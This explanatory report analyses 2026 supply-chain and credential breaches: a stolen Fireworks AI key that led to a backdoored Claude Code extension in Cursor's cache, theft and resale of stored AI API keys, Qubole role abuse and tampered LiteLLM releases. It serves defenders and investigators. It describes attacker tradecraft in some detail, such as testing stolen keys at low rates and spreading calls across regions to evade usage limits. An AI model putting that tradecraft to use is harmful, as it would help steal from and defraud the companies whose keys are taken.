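Cursor, which SpaceX owns, makes a code editor with AI assistants. It used Fireworks AI to train and run models, and shared data with it through a cloud storage bucket, to which it had given Fireworks AI a key. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) and *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (Network Security Magazine) describe how an intruder used that key to reach the computers of Cursor's users.

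1. The intruder used the key to copy data from the bucket. It contained traces, or records of sessions between users and coding agents, most of them from 2025.
2. Some traces contained working credentials. The intruder used credentials from the bucket to enter internal services, which held archived code, support records, usage figures, summaries of conversations and credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support staff.
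3. The data exposed from Cursor's internal systems included a credential for the cache that supplies extensions to Cursor's users. An extension is an add-on for the editor, and a cache is a store of copies ready for download.
4. On 29 October, the intruder used that credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache.

The key gave read-only access to the bucket, but that was enough to find other credentials, one of which could write to a system that Cursor's users trusted. An investigator who had rated the key low-risk because of its permissions would have missed steps 2 to 4.

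The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, from around 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. It tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the user's computer. According to Cursor, errors in the code and missing administrator rights stopped the installation on most Windows and Mac computers. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported that the extension also tried to collect details such as the username and public network address. It may therefore have taken data even from computers where the backdoor failed.

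Cursor published three figures that measure different groups. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the traces came from fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users and that the exposed API credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Most of the people in the traces had used Cursor in 2025 without turning on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of training. The third figure is the number of users who requested the altered versions of the extension, at most 5,000, all on one day in 2026. Someone who joined Cursor that week could have received the altered extension without having any data in the bucket.

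The reported scope of the tampering also changed. On 30 October, Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that the security firm Phorion had found an altered version, 2.1.313, on Open VSX, a public marketplace for extensions. Cursor later said that version 2.1.312 had also been altered. It explained that the intruder had placed the copies in Cursor's own cache and that Open VSX itself was unaffected. A company that searched its computers only for 2.1.313 would have missed some altered copies, while users of other editors that rely on Open VSX had less to worry about than the first report suggested.

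Cursor detected the intrusion through its monitoring, revoked the key held by Fireworks AI and replaced exposed credentials. TecnoAndroid reported that the intruder already had the marketplace credential by then. If Cursor took these measures before 29 October, as that order of events suggests, its list of exposed secrets was missing at least one. Cursor detected and blocked the last malicious activity on 1 November, three days after it removed the extension.

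ConductAtlas' *Third-Party Inference Provider Temporary Data Access* summarises a Cursor policy under which Fireworks AI and two other providers could temporarily store prompts and outputs from users without Privacy Mode, then delete them after use. The bucket was a separate store with much older records, so deleting the provider's copies of prompts would not have removed the traces that Cursor had put in the bucket to share.

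### Who knew what and when

The customers learned of their exposure at different times, and the public usually learned later still.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks AI detects misuse of its internal credentials | Fireworks AI |
| 9 October | Fireworks AI tells Uber and discloses an incident | Uber; the public, in part |
| 13 October | Uber determines that the intruder accessed drivers' data | Uber |
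| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks AI's development machines through a cloud supplier | Fireworks AI |
| 29 October | Cursor removes the altered extension | Cursor |
| 30 October | Cursor warns its customers | The public, without the link to Fireworks AI |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last malicious activity | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks AI reports access to data that at first appears synthetic | Notion |
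| 3 November | Notion disconnects and deletes its data at Fireworks AI | Notion |
| 6 November | Fireworks AI warns that real customer data may be involved | Notion |
| 8 November | Fireworks AI confirms the final set of data | Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks AI updates its notice to cover both breaches; Notion contacts affected customers | The public; Notion's affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber's notice to California bears this date; Notion's notice is public by now | Drivers and the public |
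| 11 November | Notion revokes API keys found in transcripts | Notion |
| 13 November | Cursor traces the altered extension to the key held by Fireworks AI | The public |

Fireworks AI told Uber about the credential breach three days after detecting it, and Uber needed four more days to confirm that the intruder had accessed its data. Uber's California notice is dated 28 days after that finding. Notion heard about the cloud breach nine days after it happened, but for four of the next six days the data was thought to be probably synthetic. Users of the altered extension received a warning within about a day, although Cursor took another two weeks to publish the cause.

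### Which breach reached which customer

| Customer | Breach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Credential breach | Fireworks AI told Uber 15 days before the cloud breach that the intruder had used its internal credentials |
| Notion | Probably the cloud breach | First contact came on 2 November, and press reports describe the theft alongside the cloud route |
| Cursor | Not public | Either breach could have exposed the key |

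*Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the intruder moving from the cloud supplier into Fireworks AI's development system. But UA.News elsewhere describes the Notion incident as a misuse of internal credentials. The later date of Notion's first warning makes the cloud breach the more likely cause, but does not prove it. Fireworks AI's investigators were still finding new effects of the credential breach in November.

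For Cursor, the credential breach is an obvious candidate because Fireworks AI reported that the intruder obtained secrets. But the cloud breach also reached internal data, and the altered extension appeared only five days later. Cursor could narrow this down with the bucket's access records, if it kept them. A suspicious read using the key before 24 October would rule out the cloud breach. If the first such read came after that date, either breach could be the source, because a thief can hold a key for weeks before using it.

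The answer also affects how Fireworks AI's response looks in hindsight. If the intruder obtained Cursor's key in the credential breach, Cursor had up to 20 days to replace it, from the first disclosure on 9 October until the altered extension appeared. Replacing every key in any account the stolen credentials could open might then have stopped the attack. If the key leaked in the cloud breach, Cursor had only five days, and replacing keys in early October would have helped only if the new key had never reached the development machines.

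### What each customer had to find in its own records

Uber could see logins to its environment, but a login with Fireworks AI's credentials looked like the provider's normal activity. To find the intruder's logins, Uber needed Fireworks AI to identify the stolen credential and, ideally, the times and network addresses involved. Once Uber knew which records the intruder had accessed, it could identify the drivers and the states where they lived. Fireworks AI may have known only that a customer's files contained tables of text and numbers.

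Fireworks AI could identify the stolen files, but had no labels linking most transcripts to a Notion workspace. Only Notion had the original conversations for comparison, and only Notion could readily tell whether a key in a message was one of its own and still worked. Notion's customers had to answer some questions themselves. If someone had pasted a database password into a chat, their employer would have to find out whether anyone had since used it.

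Fireworks AI could tell Cursor that a key had leaked, but it could not see everything the intruder could reach with that key. Cursor's storage logs could show what the intruder read from the bucket, and its internal tool logs could show which credentials the intruder tried next. Cursor's records of cache requests put the limit at 5,000 users. That figure is an upper bound on delivery, and a request for a version doesn't prove that the altered copy ran on the user's computer. To establish that, the user or their employer would have to examine the computer, as the security company Sophos advised.

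An Enterprise customer that heard nothing from Fireworks AI could also check the platform's audit logs, but it needed to enter a start date to see far enough back. Without one, an API search on 9 November, when the updated notice came out, would have returned records only from 10 October onwards and missed the period before Fireworks AI detected the credential breach.

### Whether deleting the data cost evidence

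When Notion deleted its data at Fireworks AI on 3 November, the working assumption was that the intruder had seen only test records. The deletion prevented anyone still inside the platform from copying the data. But if the theft happened on 24 October, the thief had already had copies for ten days.

There is no public sign that the deletion prevented Notion from finding the affected workspaces. Fireworks AI confirmed the final set of data on 8 November, five days after Notion deleted it, so at least some record of the stolen files survived. That record might have been a backup, a copy on the development machines, a log of what the intruder opened, or files that investigators had already saved. Notion also appears to have had its own copies of many conversations.

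Some evidence may still have been harder to replace. Storage systems usually record when each file was created and by which account or job. These details could help explain why transcripts were in storage despite the promise not to keep them. They could also show how long each file had been exposed, which affects whose conversations belong in scope. If Notion deleted the files before either company had copied these details, investigators would have to rely on Fireworks AI's logs, if the company had kept them long enough. Neither company has publicly described what it saved first.

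Notion could have got most of the benefit by cutting off access to the files before deleting them. Fireworks AI would then have made an encrypted copy for the investigators, recorded each file's digest and creation time, and removed the originals. The sensitive transcripts would have existed a little longer, but in a place where the intruder's old credentials no longer worked. Investigators could have used the copy to compare the supposedly synthetic records with real conversations, and might have found the mistake before 6 November.

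Uber cut its connections to Fireworks AI, and Cursor deactivated the key and ended Fireworks AI's access to its shared datasets. None of these steps requires deleting files. Cursor also rebuilt its extension marketplace and redeployed its production infrastructure, which carries the same risk to evidence as deletion.

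## Stolen customer keys and the search for a common supplier

Uber and Notion learned of their losses from Fireworks AI. A company whose AI key leaks from a supplier may find out sooner, when its own bill shows that a stranger is running models on its account. The bill doesn't show where the stranger got the key, and the company may have stored the same key with several suppliers. If enough victims compare their lists of suppliers, they can sometimes identify the source before the supplier notices a break-in.

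### Why intruders go after stored AI keys

Developers store their AI providers' keys on the platforms that run their programs. Railway and Northflank, which host customers' applications, keep them as environment variables. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, also runs Console, a web service that lets a team share access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, Console stores each workspace's keys and uses them to send the team's requests to the AI providers.

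An intruder who gets into one of these platforms can collect the keys of many companies at once. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives the example of a gateway, a program that routes requests to several AI providers and can hold a key for each. In May 2026 there was a break-in at Braintrust, a platform for testing and monitoring AI products. Commenting on it in SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security says that every such tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse".

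AI keys are also easy to turn into money. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* credits the security company's own researchers with coining the term LLMjacking, and the practice has since become a specialised trade. Researchers at Google and its incident-response business Mandiant found that some groups break into companies while others run "LLM mixers", services that pool and resell stolen access. One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for access that costs $100 to $250 from a legitimate seller, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

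Some buyers may want the access for distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenCode described its break-in as a distillation attack. Experts cited in UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* questioned that description because nobody has proved that the thieves used the keys for distillation.

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents by 30 October, starting with Fireworks AI and ending with Northflank. The authors' employer, Google-owned Wiz, later raised the count to 14 by adding Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith. The public reports describe intruders searching stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models.

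The intruders got in by different routes. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Railway blamed a weakness in the machines that build customers' software, Warp blamed a supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system it was shutting down. Infobae reports that Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group. Several suppliers of a company with a stolen key may therefore have had separate break-ins within the same few weeks.

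### What the theft looks like in a customer's records

Wiz traced the abuse of two companies' keys, both of which gave access to Amazon Bedrock, to a break-in at one of the listed platforms. Read and McCarthy did not say which one.

| Stage | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the reported theft | One test call | One test call |
| The following days | 14 to 120 calls a day | 14 to 120 calls a day |
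| Start of heavy use | About four days later | Seven days later |
| Heavy use | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours, 90% successful | About 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, over a million successful |

The test call came from a home internet address during a one-minute sweep that tried keys belonging to several organisations. A request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and then one for Opus 5.5 succeeded. A small program then called the models at a low rate, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

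Shortly before the heavy use of the first key, someone sent one call to each of many models through dozens of network addresses. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and 22 seconds after that, bulk traffic started from the same address. The thief spread the calls across Amazon's regions, so usage limits blocked only about 6% of them. The second key was more restricted and turned up in what looked like a resale pool.

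A company would not notice the early stages from its monthly bill. If it normally makes 50,000 calls a day with a key, 120 more raise its usage by 0.24%. Google's researchers also found a group that tested keys with requests too small to set off alerts. To find such calls, the company needs a record of each one, including the network address it came from and the program that made it.

Help Net Security describes a thief who registered a domain name resembling that of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale service. Even with a detailed log, someone skimming for unfamiliar names could have missed the domain.

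Heavy use is easier to spot, but there may be little time to react. In May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike recorded nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through one compromised account before usage limits slowed them. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers. If prompts are logged, a sudden mix of unrelated requests is therefore another sign of resale.

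The gap between theft and heavy use also affects how far back a company needs to search. A company that noticed the heavy use on the fourth day and searched only that day's records would date the theft too late and might rule out the right supplier. The gap can be much longer than a week. In 2024, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked a test key on the code-sharing site GitHub. Attackers tried it within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, according to SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. A company that kept 30 days of usage records would have lost the record of the first test by then.

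### The program that linked the two keys

The low-rate calls on Wiz's two keys came from the same version of the same program and ran about a minute apart for days. The shared program alone is weak evidence of a connection, because two thieves could easily use the same public tool. The matching schedule is much harder to explain unless one party was checking both keys.

That party might not have stolen the keys, since a broker can buy keys from several thieves and check them all with one program. The evidence for a common source is that both companies had used their keys heavily from the compromised platform's servers before the theft, and that the first test came within half an hour of the reported theft there. That left little time for a thief to pass the keys to someone else.

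Network addresses can connect incidents in a similar way. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that Northflank referred its customers to Wiz's article because the article contained addresses similar to those in Northflank's own incident. Such a match may indicate a link, but many unrelated people share the addresses of private networks and proxy services.

Each company saw one odd call from the sweep on its own account, but the AI provider could search its logs for every call from that address in that minute. It could then find other stolen keys, including keys the thief never used again, and warn their owners even if the platform that lost the keys had not yet noticed.

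### What the stolen access costs

Mandiant handled several LLMjacking incidents in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* cites Google's finding that charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some incidents and that total charges reached $1 million at some organisations. One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

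Wiz estimated that use of the two keys it traced cost just over $100,000 at list prices. That is about 6 cents per successful call, compared with almost $2 in the Jet Night case. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and a company that wants to limit its losses should set alerts for spending as well as for the number of calls.

Who pays for the use of stolen keys depends on the AI provider. After the theft at Railway, Amazon and Google began refunds under their fraud policies, and OpenAI reviewed claims case by case, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, applied its no-refund rule. Railway promised to cover what the AI providers would not. Claims for these losses give investigators another list of victims, although it omits anyone who has not yet noticed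 the theft.

### Finding the source from the victims

Banks face a similar problem when thieves copy payment cards. They first see fraud on many cards without knowing where the cards were copied. To find out, they search the cards' earlier purchases for a shop where most of them were used, called the common point of purchase. They can then block other cards used there during the same period, before anyone misuses them.

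With AI keys, the investigator compares suppliers instead of shops. Suppose 12 firms report that someone has abused their keys, and nine of them used the same hosting platform. If 5% of all firms use that platform, the expected number among 12 unrelated firms is 0.6. The probability that exactly nine use it is

C(12,9) × 0.05⁹ × 0.95³ = 220 × 0.05⁹ × 0.95³ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where C(12,9) is the number of ways to choose nine firms from 12. Adding the much smaller probabilities for ten, 11 and 12 firms hardly changes the result, which is about 4 in 10 billion.

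The figure of 4 in 10 billion assumes that each victim independently had a 5% chance of using the platform, so it should not be read as the probability that the platform is innocent. Firms that build AI products tend to choose similar suppliers, so the victims should be compared with other firms of that kind.

| Share of comparable firms that use the platform | Chance that at least 9 of 12 victims do |
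|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 in 10 billion |
| 20% | About 1 in 16,000 |
| 40% | About 1 in 65 |
| 60% | About 1 in 4 |

The investigator also has to consider how many suppliers were checked. If the victims' lists contain 12 suppliers, each used by 40% of comparable firms, the chance that at least one supplier appears on nine or more lists by coincidence is as high as 18%.

The way victims come to light can also distort the result. Suppose the platform has already announced a break-in, so its customers check their AI bills while most other firms do not. If this makes the platform's customers 19 times as likely as other firms to be reported as victims, they make up half of the reports despite being only 5% of firms. There would then be about a 7% chance that at least nine of the 12 were customers of the platform, even if every key had leaked somewhere else.

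An investigator can reduce these problems by giving more weight to firms that discovered the abuse before any announcement, and by asking comparable firms with no abuse which suppliers they use. The investigator can also check timing, since a firm that removed its keys from the platform long before the suspected theft should not be among the victims unless old copies survived.

The stolen keys are the best evidence. If a firm created a separate key for each supplier and the thief abused only the one stored on the platform, that single case may be stronger evidence than a long list of shared suppliers. Companies can easily set up separate keys in advance, which also lets them cancel one supplier's key without interrupting the others.

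In the example, three victims did not use the platform. They may be victims of unrelated thefts, which are common enough that these three cases don't rule out the platform as the source of the others. They may also have been connected to it without knowing. Vercel, a hosting company, traced a break-in in April 2026 to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees had linked to a work account. Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer, so Vercel's list of suppliers might not have included it.

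Vercel published the identifier of the tool's Google application, so administrators at other organisations could search for it without knowing who else was a victim. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the compromise potentially affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Context.ai learned from Vercel's information and its own further checks that the intruder had probably taken some of its users' access tokens.

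Unlike the 12 firms, card issuers can see the purchases of customers who suffered no fraud. The company that issued the AI keys is in the most similar position, because it can see which servers normally use each key and therefore which keys are probably stored on the suspected platform. After the theft at OpenCode, Anthropic and Google blocked keys that they considered compromised.

### Qubole and the account that appeared in every victim's logs

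The evidence is more direct when the supplier's name appears in the victims' records. Qubole runs data-processing and machine-learning jobs in its customers' Amazon cloud accounts. To allow this, a customer creates a role (a set of permissions that another account can temporarily take on) and authorizes Qubole's account to use it. The customer's logs then record each time Qubole's account takes on the role.

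In October 2026, the data-security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity in several of its customers' accounts and reported it to Wiz. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an intruder with Qubole's credentials entered customers' accounts between 14 and 26 October, searched each one for secrets and then downloaded files. The requests all came from the same supplier's account, so customers could link them to that supplier without calculating the odds of a coincidence.

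Qubole requests normally include a code that the customer and Qubole have agreed on, and every request from the intruder included one and succeeded. This suggests that the intruder had a list of customers' roles and codes. If so, only customers on that list could have been exposed, and Qubole is best placed to find out what was on it.

Most of the roles were no longer in use, and in most of the affected accounts the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. These customers could recognise the intruder easily, but might not have thought of Qubole as a current supplier. The other customers had to separate the intruder's requests from Qubole's legitimate traffic, because one of the two stolen identities carried both. They could do this by network address and by session name, since the names of the intruder's sessions began with "quiam-".

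Even then, a customer's standard Amazon logs could show the intruder entering and listing the storage but not which files the intruder downloaded, because recording downloads requires a separate setting.

Playtech.ro's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* reports that, according to Sentra, the intruder had dozens of victims and took millions of files from a single customer. The intruder also collected about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes. It tested credentials for Amazon accounts and for Microsoft and Okta login services, and each one that worked let it search another system.

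Qubole's customers had little information beyond these investigations. The security news site BleepingComputer could not find a public statement from Qubole, according to AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*. Administrators were advised to search their logs from 1 October, about two weeks before the first known use of the stolen identities.

Snowflake, a data-storage company, made a similar discovery in April 2026, when it linked unusual activity in a small number of customers' accounts to one outside integration. TechRadar's *Snowflake customers suffer data theft attacks after third-party issue* identifies the supplier as Anodot, an analytics company from which thieves had taken access tokens. Snowflake's own systems were not compromised. It locked the accounts that might be affected and notified their owners. Unlike any single victim,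 Snowflake could compare many customers' accounts.

### Which customers to warn

Once a platform suspects that an intruder has taken customers' keys, it has to decide whom to tell before it knows which ones.

| Platform | Whom it told to act | What it reported about the extent |
|---|---|---|
| Braintrust, May 2026 | All administrators with stored AI keys | One customer affected, and suspicious usage at three others |
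| OpenCode, October 2026 | 1.4% of Console users, by email | Everyone else unaffected |
| Railway, October 2026 | All customers | At first, probably only some users; later, at most 1.85% of workspaces |
| Northflank, October 2026 | All customers | Assume that the intruder decrypted every environment variable |

Braintrust learned of suspicious behaviour on 4 May and wrote the next day to the customers who had stored keys with it, since only they had keys to lose. The message included technical traces of the intruder, which customers could search for in their own records. Most of them may have replaced keys that nobody had accessed, but Braintrust did not have to wait for proof of theft, and its customers could report misuse that it could not see.

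OpenCode's narrower notice spared nearly 99% of its Console users the work of replacing keys. OpenCode said that anyone who had not received an email was unaffected. The email warned that keys "may have been exposed", and OpenCode described the recipients as a subset of the users who had linked outside AI providers. If OpenCode had a complete record of whose keys were in the old system, its list could have covered everyone at risk, as Braintrust's did.

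OpenCode's assurance to users it had not emailed was weak because it came the day after the break-in. Its co-founder Dax Raad said the attackers kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours. An old backup or a second compromised system could also have exposed more users. The security company Safeguard advised users who had not received an email to review their keys anyway, and to check usage from 16 October onwards, and earlier if possible.

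Northflank acted before it knew much about the intrusion. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) records that Wiz alerted the company at 11:43 UTC on 30 October and that Northflank publicly told customers to replace their environment variables at 13:40. Eighteen minutes later, it told them to assume that the intruder had decrypted all of the variables. By 15:12, several users had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. Thieves can test keys within 30 minutes, so waiting for a precise list of stolen keys could have harmed customers more than replacing some keys unnecessarily.

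Warning every customer also has drawbacks. Northflank's customers had to replace all their secrets during a major platform outage, and the instruction didn't help them decide which were most urgent. After a general warning, customers whose keys the intruder took still need a specific notice. Without one, they may replace their keys but never check what the intruder did with the stolen ones.

Railway set a broad scope at first and narrowed it later. An intruder entered its systems on 20 October, and Railway removed them the next day. UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports that Railway told all customers to replace their keys, although its early analysis suggested that only some were affected. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes the later figure of up to 100,000 workspaces as an upper limit. Railway's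 database logs showed that the intruder had searched for variables whose names matched AI keys and had favoured customers with many variables. The company could use such records to decide whom to contact first.

Railway's figures could also be used to argue for a narrower notice. It estimated the misuse of AI keys at $740,000, an average of $7.40 across 100,000 workspaces. That is far less than the cost of an hour of a developer's time, and 98% of workspaces lost nothing in this way. But the total excludes losses through other kinds of secret, such as the roughly $371,000 in cryptocurrency that thieves allegedly took using keys stored at Railway, according to social media posts. It would also have been higher if nobody had replaced a key. And on 20 October, Railway could not yet tell customers whether they were among the 98%.

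Warning everyone with a stored key, as Braintrust did, is a sensible default. A notice as narrow as OpenCode's requires complete records, while Northflank's instruction makes sense when an intruder may still be inside and the platform cannot tell which stores are safe. Every notice should tell customers to cancel the old key with the company that issued it. menow.fr's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation* points out that changing the copy stored on the platform leaves the old key working. Northflank also asked customers to check their AI usage and billing records, and on 31 October it gave all customers, including those with free accounts, access to its audit logs.

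## Tampered software releases and models

A company that has published an altered program often doesn't know who its users are, whereas a hosting platform that loses its customers' keys can at least list the keys it held. The company has to find out who fetched the altered version, and then whether the program ran on their machines. Cursor's own request records showed who had fetched it, which is how Cursor arrived at its limit of 5,000 users. Companies that publish through public registries get little more than a count of downloads.

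LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to AI models, had two tampering incidents in 2026. Because it is a gateway, an altered copy can run on the same system that holds a company's keys for several providers.

### The March release of LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attacker bypassed LiteLLM's release process, so the added code did not appear in the source code on GitHub.

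Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Daniel Hnyk, whose figures Willison (2026) passed on, counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. A company deciding which builds to check should use the longer period, since overestimating it only means some extra searching.

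LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search the logs of a company's automated builds for the two altered versions. By default, the scripts search only up to 12:44 UTC. If the 2 hours and 32 minutes PyPI reported began with the 10:39 upload, the versions were available until 13:11, and an unmodified script misses the last 27 minutes. The scripts also skip any build whose log they can't fetch, for example because it has expired, without reporting it. A company that gets "No matches found" should check how many of its builds still have logs and treat the rest as exposed.

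Many companies that installed LiteLLM that day were safe because they had pinned it, meaning they had set their installer to use one exact version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. Other companies got LiteLLM without choosing it, because another package they installed depends on it. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them allowed the altered versions to be installed.

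In version 1.82.7, the code was in the gateway component and ran only when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing that version was enough for the code to run, as Willison (2026) had noted the day before.

A company can sort its machines into the same four groups it would use after a theft. A machine that downloaded either version is exposed. If the code ran, the investigator should assume that it read every secret on the machine. Outbound traffic to the lookalike domain is good evidence that copies of those secrets left the machine. Only the logs of the systems that the secrets give access to can show misuse.

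### What the count of 2,500 organisations measures

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK (2026) linked more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 software pipelines to the March incident. A pipeline is an automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software. CloudSEK named Nvidia, Samsung, Siemens and FedEx among the organisations, and rated its confidence in each match as high or medium.

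The rating measures how clearly a leaked domain, code repository or credential belongs to the named organisation, not whether anyone used the information. CloudSEK stressed that appearing in its data does not prove a breach or data theft. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The two firms' totals are so close that both may have analysed the same material, in which case neither independently confirms the other.

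CloudSEK attributed the exposure to the 40 minutes on PyPI, but 434,000 pipelines is more than three and a half times the 119,000 downloads that PyPI counted. One download can supply several pipelines through a local copy, which might explain part of the difference. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) offers a better explanation. SOCRadar, also a security company, checked the records row by row and found that 95% of the organisations were exposed before the altered versions reached PyPI, at the end of a five-day collection run. If the 95% applies to all 2,500 organisations, the release itself could have exposed only about 125.

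A company on CloudSEK's list that finds no trace of LiteLLM on 24 March should widen its search before concluding that CloudSEK made a mistake. The search should start from about 19 March and include other tools, starting with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had altered shortly before. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blamed Trivy for LiteLLM's own compromise. They said LiteLLM's build system installed the scanner without pinning its version, and the scanner could read the passwords for publishing releases because every build step shared one environment.

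BoostSecurity Labs checked that explanation against LiteLLM's public build logs. In every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March, the build system had installed a clean version of Trivy. The sample may have missed a run that installed a tampered version, but if the passwords leaked by another route, LiteLLM may not know when the attacker first had them.

LiteLLM's customers could still learn which earlier releases were safe because LiteLLM audited releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. For each file, it calculated the digest, searched for traces of the attack and compared the contents with the source code. That comparison works regardless of how the attacker got in.

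### The October release

In October, an attacker got LiteLLM's release system to publish the malware. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) recounts LiteLLM's final analysis of the attack. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform went into a public repository. The team flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

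On 21 October, the attacker triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM had earlier allowed only one account, tied to one office laptop, to publish releases. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the project relaxed this rule that week so that two engineers could ship fixes every day. The attacker also changed the release instructions to fetch source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. LiteLLM's system then built and signed version 1.107.0 from the wrong code, while the official source for that version remained clean.

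Afterwards, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release run. But Help Net Security reports that the container image carried its own build record, which named the lookalike repository. When a maker's logs have gaps, an investigator can often learn more from the released files, because customers already hold copies that the attacker can't delete.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an internal deployment, but its explanation changed during the investigation. LiteLLM (2026) later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and left them online as a record. According to the final analysis, the attacker could reach every LiteLLM repository from 10 October. Anything released in the following 11 days needs the same comparison with its source that LiteLLM made in March. LiteLLM considers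 all versions before 1.107.0 safe.

The three ways of getting the software left customers with different exposure.

| How the customer got LiteLLM | When the altered version was available, 21 October (UTC) | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | Build logs showing 1.107.0 |
| Container images tagged v1.107.0, latest, main-latest or main-stable | 11:46 to 14:20 | Digest of the image that ran |
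| Private registry for Enterprise customers | Never | None needed |

Wiz put the PyPI downloads at about 49,000. Companies that pulled the container images come on top of that.

Container images are harder to trace because a tag such as "latest" can be moved to a different image. A company that started LiteLLM from "latest" at noon on 21 October and looks up the same tag now will find a clean image. The digest recorded on its own machines does not change, so it still identifies the image the company ran. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends that customers deploy by digest and avoid "latest" in production.

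The malware in the altered release ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The usual command for checking whether a package is installed also starts Python, so it would run the malware too. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files directly first, and warned that finding none did not rule out a compromise. Copying the disk before deleting anything would preserve the evidence.

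The malware also tried to read the gateway's database, where companies store keys for their AI providers. The security firm Socket cautioned that the code shows what the attackers wanted but does not prove that they succeeded at any particular company. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials and checking which AI models they could reach.

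### What a signature proves

A matching digest doesn't show who made a file, because someone who replaces the file can also replace a digest published next to it. To address this, the maker can sign the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file.

In October, the attacker signed LiteLLM 1.107.0 through LiteLLM's own system, so checking the signature would not have warned a customer. Comparing the source repository's name in the build record with the real name would have revealed the switch, if the customer had noticed the difference of a hyphen.

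Signatures from before the attack are still useful, but customers now need to know which signatures to accept. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and later stopped storing one.

| Image published | Signature to accept |
|---|---|
| Before 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026 | The old key |
| 24 October to 15 November | The new key |
| Since 15 November | A short-lived certificate issued to LiteLLM's release workflow |

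The old key is acceptable only on images published before the attack, so a customer has to check the date as well as the signature. LiteLLM records the new signatures in a public log that nobody can alter undetected, which makes the date easier to establish. The automated check LiteLLM recommends accepts an image if any listed key matches, so if a company leaves the old key on the list, the check will still accept images signed with it, whatever their date.

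Short-lived certificates leave no key to steal, but an attacker who could again rewrite the release workflow would still get valid ones.

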